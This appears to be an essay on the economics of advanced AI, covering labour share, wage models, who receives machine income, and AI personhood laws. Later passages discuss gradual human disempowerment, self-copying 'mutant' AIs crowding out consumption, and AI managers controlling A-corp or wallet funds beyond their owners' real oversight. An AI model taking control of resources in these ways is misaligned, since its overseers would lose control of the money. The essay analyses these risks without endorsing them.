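Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't. Energy production and logistics are likely bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. All bottleneck work is eventually automated, in the sense that machines do at least part of it, though some supplementary work may stay entirely with people. If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

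Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the economy's total computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replicate everything people do, and A is what a unit of computing power produces. This is the equation for perfect substitutes again, except that it counts people by the computation they save.

A person's wage converges to the value of the computing power needed to do their work. If the computing power needed to do an hour of a lawyer's work could produce $40 of something else, the lawyer earns $40 an hour. People who do supplementary work that firms don't automate earn less than it would cost to replicate them, since otherwise firms would automate their work too.

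Restrepo argues that comparative advantage would not prevent this, though some people expect it to. Two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, so people and machines might each specialise too. But in Restrepo's account, if people alone did some bottleneck task, the supply of that task would stay fixed while everything else grew, and it would soon become profitable to use machines for it too. People would still have work, but the cost of machines would determine their wages.

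Labour's share of income can't exceed H/(Q + H), where H is the combined computing capacity of human brains and Q is that of computers. This limit tends to zero as Q grows. Restrepo puts the capacity of a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and the world's present computing capacity at about 10^21. For eight billion brains to fall to 1% of the total, computing capacity would have to grow by a factor of between about eight million and eight hundred million. At one doubling every two years, that would take 46 to 59 years. It could happen much sooner if machines can do people's work with less computation than a brain uses. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing capacity could reach 10^54 in the long run, which would reduce labour's share to almost zero.

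Restrepo expects average wages to be higher after this transition than before it. This assumes that the computation needed for each task eventually stops falling. If better software cut the computation needed for an hour of legal work by 90%, and the value of computing power stayed the same, the lawyer's hourly wage would fall from $40 to $4.

### Rising wages and a falling share

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models a much earlier stage of automation. In the model, AI replaces people in some tasks but makes labour as a whole more productive, so better AI raises output, wages and the returns to capital. Wages fall if AI can replace labour easily enough, but Yango considers the required elasticity of substitution implausibly high compared with existing estimates. Those estimates come from the past, so the result is better evidence about the next few years than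 about near-full automation.

Average wages can also rise while most people lose their jobs. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, treat a job as a bundle of tasks that needs a person as long as at least one core task does. As automation advances, fewer jobs meet that condition, but pay in the remaining ones can hold steady or rise. If nine in ten jobs disappeared and pay in the rest doubled, total wages would fall by 80%, while statistics on average pay per job would show a doubling.

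In Edhan and Hellman's account, workers' savings at first pay for some of the new machines, so automation can undermine itself by cutting the wages that help fund it. After what they call breakaway, the income from capital and artificial labour is enough to fund further automation. Before breakaway, workers still have savings they could withhold, even if firms no longer need much of their work.

New kinds of work might restore some of labour's share. Bond and Kremens describe a 2018 model by Acemoglu and Restrepo in which automation makes labour cheaper, which discourages further automation and encourages firms to create new tasks for people. The labour share can then hold steady if capital is expensive enough to rent. This is a good reason to doubt that the share will keep falling while people are still better than machines at many things.

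Creating new jobs does much less to support labour's share of income under near-full automation. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine old tasks. Prompt engineering, for example, involves deciding on the desired output, writing an instruction, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before chatbots existed. If machines can already do the tasks that make up a new job, they can do the job as soon as somebody invents it. Forethought counts the Acemoglu and Restrepo model among those in which the labour share falls towards zero once automation is sufficiently advanced.

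Wages can recover without new tasks if enough capital accumulates. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, AI quickly automates a large fraction of tasks and wages collapse, but a long tail of hard tasks remains. Around the ninth year, there is enough capital to make labour scarce again, and wages start to grow. This recovery depends on people keeping the remaining tasks, either because machines can't do them or because law, custom or buyers' preferences reserve them for humans.

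### When wages fall below subsistence

Wages could collapse and still be enough to live on. In Korinek and Suh's simulations of full automation, wages end at about 36% of their starting level. That would be a terrible loss for most families, but about a third of an average wage in a rich country is still well above what a person needs to survive. Wages also stop falling at that level, because as long as the economy can keep adding machines without running short of anything else, each new machine produces as much as the last and each person's output holds steady.

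Wages can go much lower if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals or land. Each extra machine then adds less to output than the one before, and people who do the same work as machines add less too. Owners stop adding machines when one earns only enough to cover its wear and the return they require. In Korinek and Suh's version of the model with a fixed resource, the long-run wage is

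w = R = ρ + δ

where δ is the yearly rate of wear and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. Both w and R are for a machine that does one person's work and costs one unit of output to build. Korinek and Suh use 10% for wear and 4% for discounting, so the yearly wage is 14% of the machine's price. If such a machine cost $50,000, people would earn $7,000 a year. If the price fell to $5,000, they would earn $700.

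So wages fall below subsistence when owning a machine that does a person's work costs less per year than keeping the person alive, and machines are so plentiful that they earn no more than they cost. Korinek's earlier model of human and machine populations implies much the same. In that model, once machines have multiplied until they earn only enough to cover their upkeep, the human wage is below human upkeep if machines do more work per unit of upkeep than people do.

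A fixed resource, such as minerals or land, also removes the protection that an endless supply of hard-to-automate tasks would otherwise give wages. Korinek and Suh simulate slow automation, in which machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Wages grow forever without a fixed resource, but if one receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years and labour is no longer scarce after twenty-five, because the shortage of that resource limits the growth of the capital that would have kept labour valuable.

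Better technology (a higher A), however, raises wages along with the return to capital, and A can keep rising if machines also do research. The cost of living could also change. Machines might make food so cheaply that $700 a year would buy enough to eat, or demand for land for solar farms and data centres might raise the price of farmland until $700 no longer bought enough. People whose wages didn't cover their living costs would need income from land or machines, or support from someone who had it.

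## What could keep human wages a large share

In the models where wages shrink to almost nothing as a share of income, buyers don't care who made what they buy. If people wanted some things because a person provides them, wages could make up most of a country's income even if machines made almost everything. Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch, explained how in the Forethought essay on labour as a luxury, although he expects labour's share of income to fall anyway.

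### Plentiful machine goods and scarce people

Only people can provide some goods, such as a cello recital by a human, even if a robot could play as well as any cellist. These human-intrinsic goods stay scarce however good machines become, because the number of workers who can provide them can't exceed the human population, while the supply of everything else can grow enormously.

Trammell's example uses a utility function, a formula that scores how well off people are with different amounts of two goods:

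u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

K is machine output per person, and L is the human work per person that goes into human-intrinsic goods. The first part of the score rises towards 10 as machine output grows, and the second rises towards 1 as human work grows. The formula doesn't favour labour, since machines can add up to ten times as much to people's lives as human work can, and someone with enough machine goods could live well without any human work.

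What people will pay for another unit of a good depends on how much that unit adds to their score. Another unit of machine output adds 10e^−K, and another unit of human work adds e^−L. Prices have to be proportional to these amounts, since otherwise buyers could do better by moving money from one good to the other. Multiplying each price by the quantity sold gives total spending, so

labour share = Le^−L / (Le^−L + 10Ke^−K)

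If human labour stays at 1 while machine output grows, the formula gives these figures:

| Machine output per person | Value of one more unit of it | Spending on machine output | Spending on human work | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0045 | 0.37 | 99% |

When each person has one unit of machine output, people still value another unit ten times as much as another unit of human work, so human work gets one-eleventh of their spending. With five units each, another unit is worth only about one fifty-fifth as much as before, so total spending on machine goods falls by about 90%, even though people have five times as many. The value of human work hasn't changed, so it now gets slightly more than half of all spending. With ten units each, the value of another unit falls to less than a hundredth of what it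 was at five, and nearly all spending goes to human work.

The labour share falls before it rises. It drops from 29% at a tenth of a unit of machine output to its lowest point, 9%, at one unit. A labour share that is falling today could therefore still rise later.

Labour's share depends on how quickly people tire of machine goods. If the value of another unit halves every time the quantity doubles, spending on machine goods stays constant. Labour's share rises only if the value falls by more than half, which eventually happens if there is a limit to how much machine goods can benefit people.

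Computing power has behaved a bit like this. In a June 2026 conversation with Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited a finding by the economist Chad Jones that computing takes a falling share of spending, although the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold. But new uses can stop a plentiful good from getting cheap. Patel pointed out that an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, because better AI models have made its time more valuable.

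Standard growth models exclude Trammell's possibility because they have only one kind of output, which can be either consumed or turned into new machines. In those models, labour keeps a high share of income only if making machines also requires people. In Trammell's version, machines build machines without human help, and human labour is scarce only in producing what consumers buy.

### The last 0.1% of the work

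The forecasting researcher Ozzie Gooen made a similar case about production in the comments on *Four futures for cognitive labor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Gooen argued that even a tiny human bottleneck would eventually matter a great deal. If people do 0.1% of a process and machines do the rest almost for free, buyers end up paying mostly for the 0.1%. Gooen's example was solar power, where panels have become far cheaper but installation hasn't.

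People doing 0.1% of the work could earn most of the income if other work cannot easily replace theirs. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines an economy in which an essential physical task always needs people and the elasticity of substitution between physical and cognitive work is exactly 1. Labour's share of income settles at the weight of physical work in production, so if that weight were 0.1%, people would get 0.1% of income forever. With the same weight but an elasticity of 0.5, the constant-elasticity formula gives people half of all income once there are about a thousand units of capital per worker, and more as capital per worker grows further.

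Matthew Barnett, who also writes about the economics of AI, accepted Gooen's point in theory but expected such bottlenecks to be insignificant in practice. He compared AI to immigration. If buyers strongly preferred services from natives, natives would earn most of the wages no matter how many immigrants arrived. But he expected natives' share of wages to fall almost in line with their share of the population, because immigrants can learn to do the same jobs about as well and buyers rarely care much who made a product.

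Barnett conceded that the analogy to immigration is imperfect, since immigrants spend money as well as earn it, while AI systems might only produce. This could matter a lot, because immigrants bring their own tastes to the market, whereas human tastes would still determine what sells if machines didn't buy anything. Gooen expected people to stop being useful eventually, but his argument concerned the period before that, which he thought might last for decades.

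Near-full automation removes the bottlenecks caused by tasks machines can't do. Human wages would then remain a large share only where buyers insist on a human or the law requires one, so Barnett's claim about buyers matters more than Gooen's claim about production.

### What buyers pay for a human maker

In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, makes the fullest case that buyers do care whether a human does the work. He expects spending to move into what he calls the relational sector, where the human is part of what the customer is buying. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as art, and counts nearly 50 million US jobs in such sectors. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy rather than one of many raised the value of a human-made print by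 44%, but raised that of an AI-made print by only 21%.

Richer people also seem to want more of this kind of work. In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, Hubmer (2023) found from consumer spending data that higher-income US households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. Trammell's formula gives the same pattern. In the economy with five units of machine output, someone with less than 38% of the average income buys only machine goods, while the very richest spend about five-sixths of their money on human work.

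Some jobs have also survived technology that could have replaced them. US restaurants have had tablets that take orders and payments since 2013, but the country still has 1.9 million waiters, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*. It also has more than 200,000 musicians and composers, more than at any time since 1850. But a reader of the article pointed out that the population has grown much faster than the number of musicians since 1900, so there are only about half as many per person as there were then. People still want live music, but recordings have replaced much of musicians' work.

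The best direct test of Barnett's claim supports him, at least for one product. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, had people design simple computer games with the help of an AI coding agent, and had an AI system design others on its own. Buyers who knew nothing about the designers would pay 6.8 cents more on average for the AI system's games. Buyers who knew who had designed each game would pay 6.0 cents more, and the difference between the two groups was too small to distinguish from chance. The informed buyers remembered who had designed 93% of the games, so they had noticed the information, but it didn't make them pay more for human work.

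A preference for human work also does little for workers if buyers can't tell which work is human. Telling people that AI made a picture usually lowers their opinion of it. But *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which more than 11,000 people looked at 50 unlabelled pictures, about half of them AI-made. Whatever they thought of AI art, between a third and two-fifths of them chose as their favourite an AI-made picture that they believed a human had made. Without trustworthy labels, sellers of machine-made pictures could collect much of the extra money that buyers meant for human artists.

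Neither study provides much evidence on nursing or teaching, where customers meet the provider and may want a relationship with that particular person. A one-minute game from a stranger is close to the least favourable case for human labour, and a unique art print is close to the most favourable. Imas told Patel that economists don't have the data to say which jobs are relational, so any estimate of the relational sector's size under near-full automation is largely a guess.

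### Competing uses for the money

Trammell accepts that people will pay extra for some human-intrinsic goods, but he expects this to slow the fall in the labour share rather than reverse it. In his formula, only human work stays scarce. But natural beaches, minerals, historical artefacts, clear flight paths for private jets and anything protected by a patent would also be scarce. Mining is about 1.2% of US gross domestic product today. Arts, entertainment and recreation together are 1.1%, and wages make up only about half of that. We can't tell from these figures which would dominate a much richer economy, but human performance has no clear lead today.

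Contests could also absorb any amount of machine output, because each side wants more than the other. If both parties to a lawsuit double their spending on AI lawyers, neither gains an advantage, but neither can safely cut back. In the central case, Trammell expects the price of whatever the two sides compete with to halve when its total supply doubles, so the contest's share of income stays constant. That share could fall for litigation if the facts decided the case once both sides had enough lawyers, or keep rising for arms if the bigger army always won.

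Some people may never have all they want. Trammell imagines a utilitarian (someone who wants as much total happiness as possible) who can turn each unit of capital into a happy artificial mind and values the thousandth as much as the first. Others might want many more years of life. Such people would also save more than people who already had enough, so they would own a growing share of the wealth. Once machines can build machines, a single very rich person who always wanted more capital could in principle drive the labour share to zero.

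Human-intrinsic goods also take up time, which is perhaps the most serious problem for the optimistic case. Nobody has to spend an evening with the workers who made their car, but they do have to sit through a concert. Trammell changes the formula to allow for this:

u(K, L) = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L

L is now the fraction of their time that people spend on human-intrinsic goods, and N is the quality of what machines offer. Spending all one's time on human-intrinsic goods is worth 1, and spending it all on machine goods is worth N(1 − e^−K), where K is machine output. Once the second value passes 1, nobody wants human-intrinsic goods, even for free. If N is 2, this happens when K reaches about 0.7. Trammell's example is a rich passenger who prefers a driverless taxi and wouldn't take one with a human driver even if the ride were free.

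This formula is too strict because it makes people choose entirely one or the other. Most people like some variety, and some would still want an hour with a human therapist however good the films were. But the formula shows that a fixed supply of human work can lose its value, which it kept in the first formula.

New products may matter even more. Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 who predict that people will have all the horses, cheese and yurts they want and will spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, singers still receive a negligible share of spending, because people invented cars and smartphones. Trammell reads Hubmer's results as showing a similar pattern, in which technology kept creating new uses for capital, and this outweighed richer households' tendency to buy more labour-intensive things.

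Imas replies that singers are the wrong comparison. Doctors now spend much of the day on paperwork. If machines took that over, a person would still explain the diagnosis, and that might become what patients pay for. He and Trammell therefore disagree mostly about how much of today's service work people want from a human. Imas claims only that the labour share will remain substantial, which is compatible with a large fall.

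### Why the share might stop above zero

The economist Brian Albrecht also expects labour to keep some share of income, but because of the supply of machines rather than buyers' tastes. Firms will pay for another machine as long as it adds enough to output, and savers will fund it as long as the return covers its loss of value and compensates them for waiting. Normally each extra machine adds less than the last, so the return eventually falls to the minimum that savers accept, and the stock of machines stops growing. Unless people and machines are perfect substitutes, the labour share goes to zero only if the return stays above that minimum forever.

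Albrecht argues that rapid progress in AI raises the minimum return savers need, because this year's chips lose value when better ones arrive. If machines lose 30% of their value each year and savers want another 3% for waiting, the return has to stay above 33%. If adding machines would push it lower, savers would stop adding them, and capital's share might stop at 70% or 80%.

The constant-elasticity formula gives a rough estimate of this. With an elasticity of 2, capital's share settles at the return machines approach as they become extremely plentiful, divided by the return savers require. If those returns are 25% and 33%, capital gets about 76% of income and labour about 24%.

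This is a good objection to treating a labour share of zero as inevitable, but it protects labour's share less than the 33% suggests. Chips become obsolete because newer ones do more for the same money, so the amount of machine work can keep growing, and labour's share can keep falling, even if the value of the machines doesn't grow. Albrecht's exception for perfect substitutes also comes close to describing near-full automation, apart from human-intrinsic goods and jobs that the law reserves for people.

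### Jobs reserved for people

A society could reserve some jobs for humans even though machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. With enough of these jobs, labour would stay scarce and wages could grow indefinitely.

Korinek and Suh simulate a government that limits automation so that wages grow as fast as possible. In a scenario where machines could do everything within 20 years, the government does nothing until about year 14, then allows automation only as fast as it can go without wages falling behind output. Wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first but eventually reaches almost 100% of what the country could have produced. Workers would have a large share of an economy that is tiny compared with the one they could have had. A government able to enforce these limits could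 presumably also let the machines work, tax their owners and give people far more.

Reserving jobs for humans may also be hard to sustain. Korinek and Suh think that if AI judges were demonstrably fairer than human ones, it might become untenable to leave many cases to humans. Customers might not be able to tell a robot priest from a human one. Trammell told Patel that he considers professional licensing and human-only political roles "transitional", because political systems run by AI would tend to outcompete others once they were much more efficient. Nottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that high pay in the remaining human jobs would also make automating them more profitable.

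Wages from jobs that the law reserves for humans last only while somebody can still make firms obey that law. Such wages are therefore more a result of political control than a source of it.

### When work and income disagree

If the last row of Trammell's table came true, machines would grow the food, build the houses and run the power stations, while people earned 99% of all income by singing, teaching and looking after each other. The argument that work and income show who dominates would then give conflicting answers, machines if judged by work and people if judged by income.

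The shares of work and income differ only if work is measured by what gets done. If it were measured by pay, people would be doing 99% of the work, but that figure would just repeat their share of income. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the two shares as separate pieces of evidence.

The argument also depends on whether people could live without machines, and a high wage share doesn't show that they could. Someone who spends 99% of their income on concerts and very little on food still needs the food. In the last row, machine goods provide about 94% of people's total score, and human-intrinsic goods provide the other 6%. Wages are high because another unit of machine output is worth almost nothing, even though people still need the first few units.

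So the argument doesn't establish that machines dominate people in this economy, because it requires machines to be far ahead on every sign. A defender could drop income and rely on work and dependence alone, but then the labour share, the subject of most of the economic debate, would no longer be part of the case. High wages would even count against the case to some extent, because they require buyers who want human company and can pay for it. Those buyers would probably be people, since AI systems that spent their own money would have no obvious reason to buy recitals.

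### Pay for a few stars

Trammell's formula treats all human work as interchangeable, so it can't show who earns the wages. He warns that the labour share might stay above zero only because of what a few top entertainers earn, while everyone else's wages fell towards zero as a share of income.

Imagine a country with 100 million workers and a national income of $100 trillion. Ten thousand stars earn half of it, or $5 billion each. The other workers together earn 2%, or about $20,000 each. The labour share is 52%, the same as in the middle row of Trammell's table, but nearly all workers earn about what they would if the labour share were 2%.

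Korinek and Suh get a similar result when workers differ in the most complex task they can do. As automation advances, a shrinking group at the top earns more and more, and everyone else's wage falls to what a machine earns. Average pay per job can hide this, as in Edhan and Hellman's model.

Whether this happens depends a lot on what kind of human work people want. One singer can reach a billion listeners through recordings, but a nurse can look after only a few patients at a time. If Imas is right that most of the demand is for care, teaching and hospitality, the pay would have to be spread across millions of people. If the demand is mostly for famous performers, a few thousand could take nearly all of the pay.

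We could then infer very little about humanity's position relative to machines from a labour share of 52%. The stars might have some influence because they could refuse to perform, but most people would have no more bargaining power from their work than if wages had almost disappeared.

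## Who receives what machines earn

When human wages are only a few percent of income, most people's living standards depend on who receives the rest. In the earlier 100-unit economy, 5 units go to human wages, 60 to machine services and 35 to land and other capital. People receive all 100 units if they own the machines, but only 40 if the machines own themselves.

Matthew Barnett told Ozzie Gooen, in their exchange about bottlenecks, that human wages are 5% of income whether people own AI systems or AI systems own their own labour. Wages are small compared with capital income in both cases, and in the second they are also small compared with what the AI systems earn. Barnett added that people could still live well without high wages, as rich retirees do. So we can't tell from a forecast that human wages will almost disappear whether people as a whole will receive all of a country's income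 or well under half of it.

### Income that goes to human owners

Tom Davidson, who studies risks from advanced AI, expects people to keep most of the income. His *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is a response to a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, which argues that people would lose economic influence once their work stopped being valuable. Davidson has a reply for each thing that might happen to machine wages:

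- If machines earn no wages, all income is capital income, and it goes to people.
- If machines do earn wages, competition among copies may drive their pay down to subsistence, so that people's income from capital exceeds what machines earn.
- If machines earn much more than subsistence, governments can tax their wages at more than 50% and give the money to people.

The reply about machines without wages is correct in the basic case, where the law stays as it is. Davidson also sees no reason for competition to change that law, because an owner can let AI systems make as much money as possible, without any supervision, and still own the proceeds. A rival whose systems owned themselves would have no obvious advantage. But Davidson expects ownership to become very concentrated, so the people who receive the proceeds could be a small fraction of humanity.

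Kulveit answered that people can receive income in name but have very little say in how it is used. His example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which descends from the customs collectors of about the thirteenth century. Medieval kings had a lot of influence over customs duties and could spend the revenue, whereas the present king has practically no say in either. The comparison isn't exact, because Parliament also took away the monarch's legal right to spend the money, and the owners in the imagined economy still have theirs. But like the Merovingian king's allowance, it illustrates how someone can receive money without controlling it.

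People could own everything and still consume nothing. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which AI can produce either consumer goods or copies of itself. Some machines are "mutants" that copy themselves faster than one for one, and buyers can't always tell them from machines that work properly. In every stable outcome of the model, the mutants spread until all economic activity consists of AI producing AI and people consume nothing.

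In this model, AI is an input to production, like a tractor, so it can crowd people out without owning property. But the result depends on buyers being unable to tell the machines apart. Real owners who received nothing for several years would probably notice, and could then switch to other machines if they still had effective control. The model is therefore better evidence that human ownership can fail to benefit people than that it would fail.

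### Many machines at bare upkeep

Davidson's reply about subsistence pay applies to self-owning machines. People can make another copy of an AI system as soon as they have the chips and electricity to run it, so machines could quickly multiply until each earned only its upkeep, as in Korinek's model. Thomas Malthus, an English economist, expected human workers' pay to fall to subsistence in much the same way, as they had more children.

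However, machines can earn a large share of income in total even if each one earns little. If the country's income were 100 units, machines would receive 60% of it whether 60 machines earned 1 unit each or 600 machines earned a tenth of a unit each.

A version of Korinek's production equation shows what competition does to the total. Suppose land and other capital are fixed in quantity and receive 35% of output, and machines and people are perfect substitutes:

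Y = T^0.35 × (L_h + L_m)^0.65

L_h and L_m are human and machine labour, as before, but T now includes other capital as well as land. Human labour is 5 and there are 60 machines. Each machine earns 1 unit a year and needs half a unit for upkeep, so adding machines is worthwhile until pay has halved.

| | 60 machines | 466 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 362 |
| Pay per machine | 1 | 0.5 |
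| Total machine pay | 60 | 233 |
| Machines' share of income | 60% | 64% |
| Machine pay left after upkeep | 30 | 0 |
| Human wages | 5 | 2.5 |
| Income from land and other capital | 35 | 127 |

Pay per machine falls by half, but the machines' share of income rises. Human and machine work together always receive 65% of output in this formula, and machines do a growing share of that work. Davidson's claim that people would receive more than machines is false here, since machines receive 233 units and people only about 129. People would receive more only if land and other scarce property received at least about half of all income. That could happen if, for instance, energy or minerals became the main limit on growth, but low machine pay doesn't guarantee it.

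Still, he is right that people have money to spare and the machines don't. The 466 machines spend everything they earn on electricity, repairs and replacement parts, so they have nothing left for land, lawyers or political advertising. People have 129 units, more than three times as much as before the machines multiplied, and can spend whatever remains after living costs as they like. The gain goes entirely to people with property, since human wages fall by half.

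If people owned these machines, they would receive all 362 units of income instead of 129, but they would have to spend 233 on upkeep, which would leave them with the same 129. Machines that owned themselves would receive that 233 and spend all of it on upkeep, so they would be, in Korinek's phrase, "emancipated but broke." Human ownership would therefore raise people's share of income from 36% to 100% without changing how much they can spend.

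This weakens the case for treating income as a sign of domination. Money gives its owner power mainly because the owner can choose how to spend it, and a machine that earns only enough for its upkeep has to spend it all to keep running. Income left after upkeep is therefore better evidence of command over resources than total income is. By that measure, self-owning machines would have 30 units when there were 60 of them and none once there were 466.

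Upkeep can also be hard to define. If customers always want the latest model, a machine may have to buy upgrades to stay in business, and those upgrades also make it more capable. A machine with a patent, or with a reputation that copies couldn't share, might earn far more than its upkeep and save the difference. Human ownership could gradually shrink in this way even while most machines stayed poor.

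### Taxes on machine wages

Davidson proposes a tax for the case where machines earn well above subsistence, and it could work there. Suppose the government limited the number of machines to 60, perhaps by licensing them, and each earned 1 unit and needed only half of it for upkeep. A 50% tax would raise 30 units and still leave enough to run every machine, and people's income would rise from 40 to 70. A rate above 50% would be too high here, though it would be fine if upkeep were a tenth of pay.

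The same tax would eliminate most of the machines if they were already earning only enough for upkeep. With 466 machines earning half a unit each, a 50% tax would leave each with a quarter of a unit, half of what it needs. Machines would wear out without being replaced until only 60 were left, at which point each would earn 1 unit before tax and keep the half unit it needs. Output would fall from 362 units to 100. The tax would raise 30 units, but even with that revenue, people would have 70 units instead of 129.

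In this model, any tax on machines that earn only their upkeep lowers people's total income, because the machines it eliminates had been adding at least as much to output as they used up. A low tax reduces that income only slightly. A 10% tax would cut the number of machines by about a quarter, but people's combined income, including the tax revenue, would fall only from 129 to 126. The government would collect 19 units, which it could give to people without property. A tax on land could raise the same amount without eliminating any machines, because landowners can't reduce the amount of land.

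Kulveit objects to taxation mainly because people would depend more heavily on the state, which has to enforce both taxes and property rights. Davidson replied that property already depends completely on the state. That is true, but a worker who loses the state's support today can still offer work that somebody needs, unlike a person who lives on a share of a robot tax.

Davidson also suggests that the state could reduce this dependence by giving everyone money from taxes on AI, requiring them by law to invest it, and letting them spend only the yearly returns. People would then have incomes of their own without the government having to vote for new payments each year, though it would still have to protect the investments.

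### Rich people and poor machines

The economists Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan agree on a future much like the one with 466 machines. Caplan describes it in *What the Future Holds*, which he presents as a plain-English translation of Hanson's views. In this future, wages fall to subsistence for people and robots alike, because intelligent machines are cheap and nearly perfect substitutes for people. Robots have to live on their wages, but people also own land, capital and vast numbers of robots, so they consume far more than they need to survive.

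Caplan's slogan is "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon argued that growing populations make people richer over time because people are inventive.

Hanson and Caplan agree about the economics, but Hanson's summary sounds much bleaker. He counts robots among humanity's descendants, so he expects nearly all of our descendants to live close to subsistence while a tiny fraction stay rich. Caplan replies that if robots have no mental states, they don't consume wages any more than his toaster eats bread, and the future looks extremely bright. Whether machines have minds therefore matters a lot for whether this economy is good, though it doesn't change how much money anyone has.

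In the economy with 466 machines, machines do about 99% of the work and receive 64% of the income, but these shares may not reveal who dominates. Suppose a small group of landowners lived in luxury among a huge number of labourers who spent every penny on food. Hardly anyone would conclude that the labourers were in charge, even if they did most of the work and received most of the income.

### What the law allows

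As of December 2026, no country appears to let an AI system own property in its own name. Salib and Goldstein (2026) write in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that under existing law, AI systems are the property of the companies that create them.

Governments have discussed changing this. The European Parliament suggested a category of "electronic persons" in a 2017 resolution. A discussion paper by the UK's Law Commission considered separate legal personality for AI but made no proposals, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined an idea for "non-human corporations" in the Financial Times, according to Brakel's *Should AIs be people too?* (2026). Brakel works at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that opposes the idea. The article also cites a poll from the same month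 in which 77% of registered US voters said people should always treat AI as a tool, while 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

Several US states have gone in the opposite direction from Milei. Since 2022, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills that ban legal personhood for AI, declare that AI isn't conscious, or do something similar, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. Four states have passed them:

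- Idaho acted in 2022. Its statute, reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, says that AI "shall not be granted personhood", along with animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment.
- North Dakota's ban on legal personhood for AI became law in April 2023, as Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) reported.
- Utah followed in 2024. Its law, like Idaho's, prevents government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.
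- Tennessee's law dates from April 2026. FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, summarises it as clarifying that "person" in the state's code does not include AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware or any type of machine.

Oklahoma nearly became the fifth state with such a ban. Its House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The bill then stalled in the state Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). The Regulatory Review also listed bills in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri as pending in June 2026. Ohio's bill is the most detailed about money. It would bar AI systems from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as company executives, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying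 AI systems*.

Many of the bills' supporters want to stop companies from blaming their software when something goes wrong, and some have religious reasons for supporting them. Opponents have started to challenge the laws in court. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has sued over Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers.

A personhood ban keeps legal ownership of the 60 units with humans, at least in that state, but it does much less to determine who decides how to spend them. Idaho's statute, for example, expressly leaves the status of existing corporations unchanged, and a corporation can follow an AI system's instructions even if the system is not a legal person.

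### Money that machines control but don't own

An AI system could already control money in practice through a company. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but its rules for limited liability companies are looser. To form one, a founder has to file little more than the company's name and the name and address of an agent in the state. Some legal scholars, including Shawn Bayern, argue that existing law allows software to run such a company. The founder could write an operating agreement that commits the company to whatever an AI system decides, then give the system access to the company's bank account.

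A software wallet, which stores the keys to cryptocurrency, works without a company. The Bitcoin network transfers money when it receives a valid digital signature, without checking whether a person or a program produced it. A court would presumably still rule that the coins belonged to the person who set up the wallet. But if only the AI system had the key, that person would own coins they couldn't spend.

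In *How to Count AIs* (2026), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a legal form for such arrangements. They worry that it is hard to find out which AI system caused some harm, because AI systems can copy themselves, merge and vanish. Under their proposal, AI systems would act through an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal person that could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The law would require identifiable humans to own it and disclose their ownership, but AI systems would run it.

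The human owner would give a secret digital key to an AI manager, which could take any legally permitted action on the A-corp's behalf. The manager could also issue tokens with narrower powers. In one of the proposal's examples, an AI assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home's internet connection. One copy is allowed to inspect the network settings but not change them, while another is allowed to spend up to $100. Banks and sellers would check the token and wouldn't need to know which copy they were dealing with. If something went wrong, investigators could trace the tokens back to the A-corp and its owner.

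Arbel and colleagues expect this to make AI systems behave better, because the systems need money and computing power to achieve any goal. If an A-corp harmed someone, a court could take some of its assets, leaving its managers with fewer resources. The managers would therefore be careful about which other systems they trusted with the key. They could hire systems with different goals and, in return, let them use some of the A-corp's resources for those goals.

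An A-corp's profits would legally belong to its human owners, and statisticians would probably record them as people's capital income. But an AI manager with the full key could spend the assets however it liked, and its payments to other AI systems would appear in the accounts as ordinary business costs. In an economy of A-corps, the statistics could therefore show people receiving all 100 units while AI managers decided what happened to most of them.

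### The case for letting machines own property

Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems should have the rights to own property, make contracts, and sue people who harm them, because this would make humans safer. Their argument concerns systems that are at least as capable as people and have somewhat different goals from their owners. It doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious.

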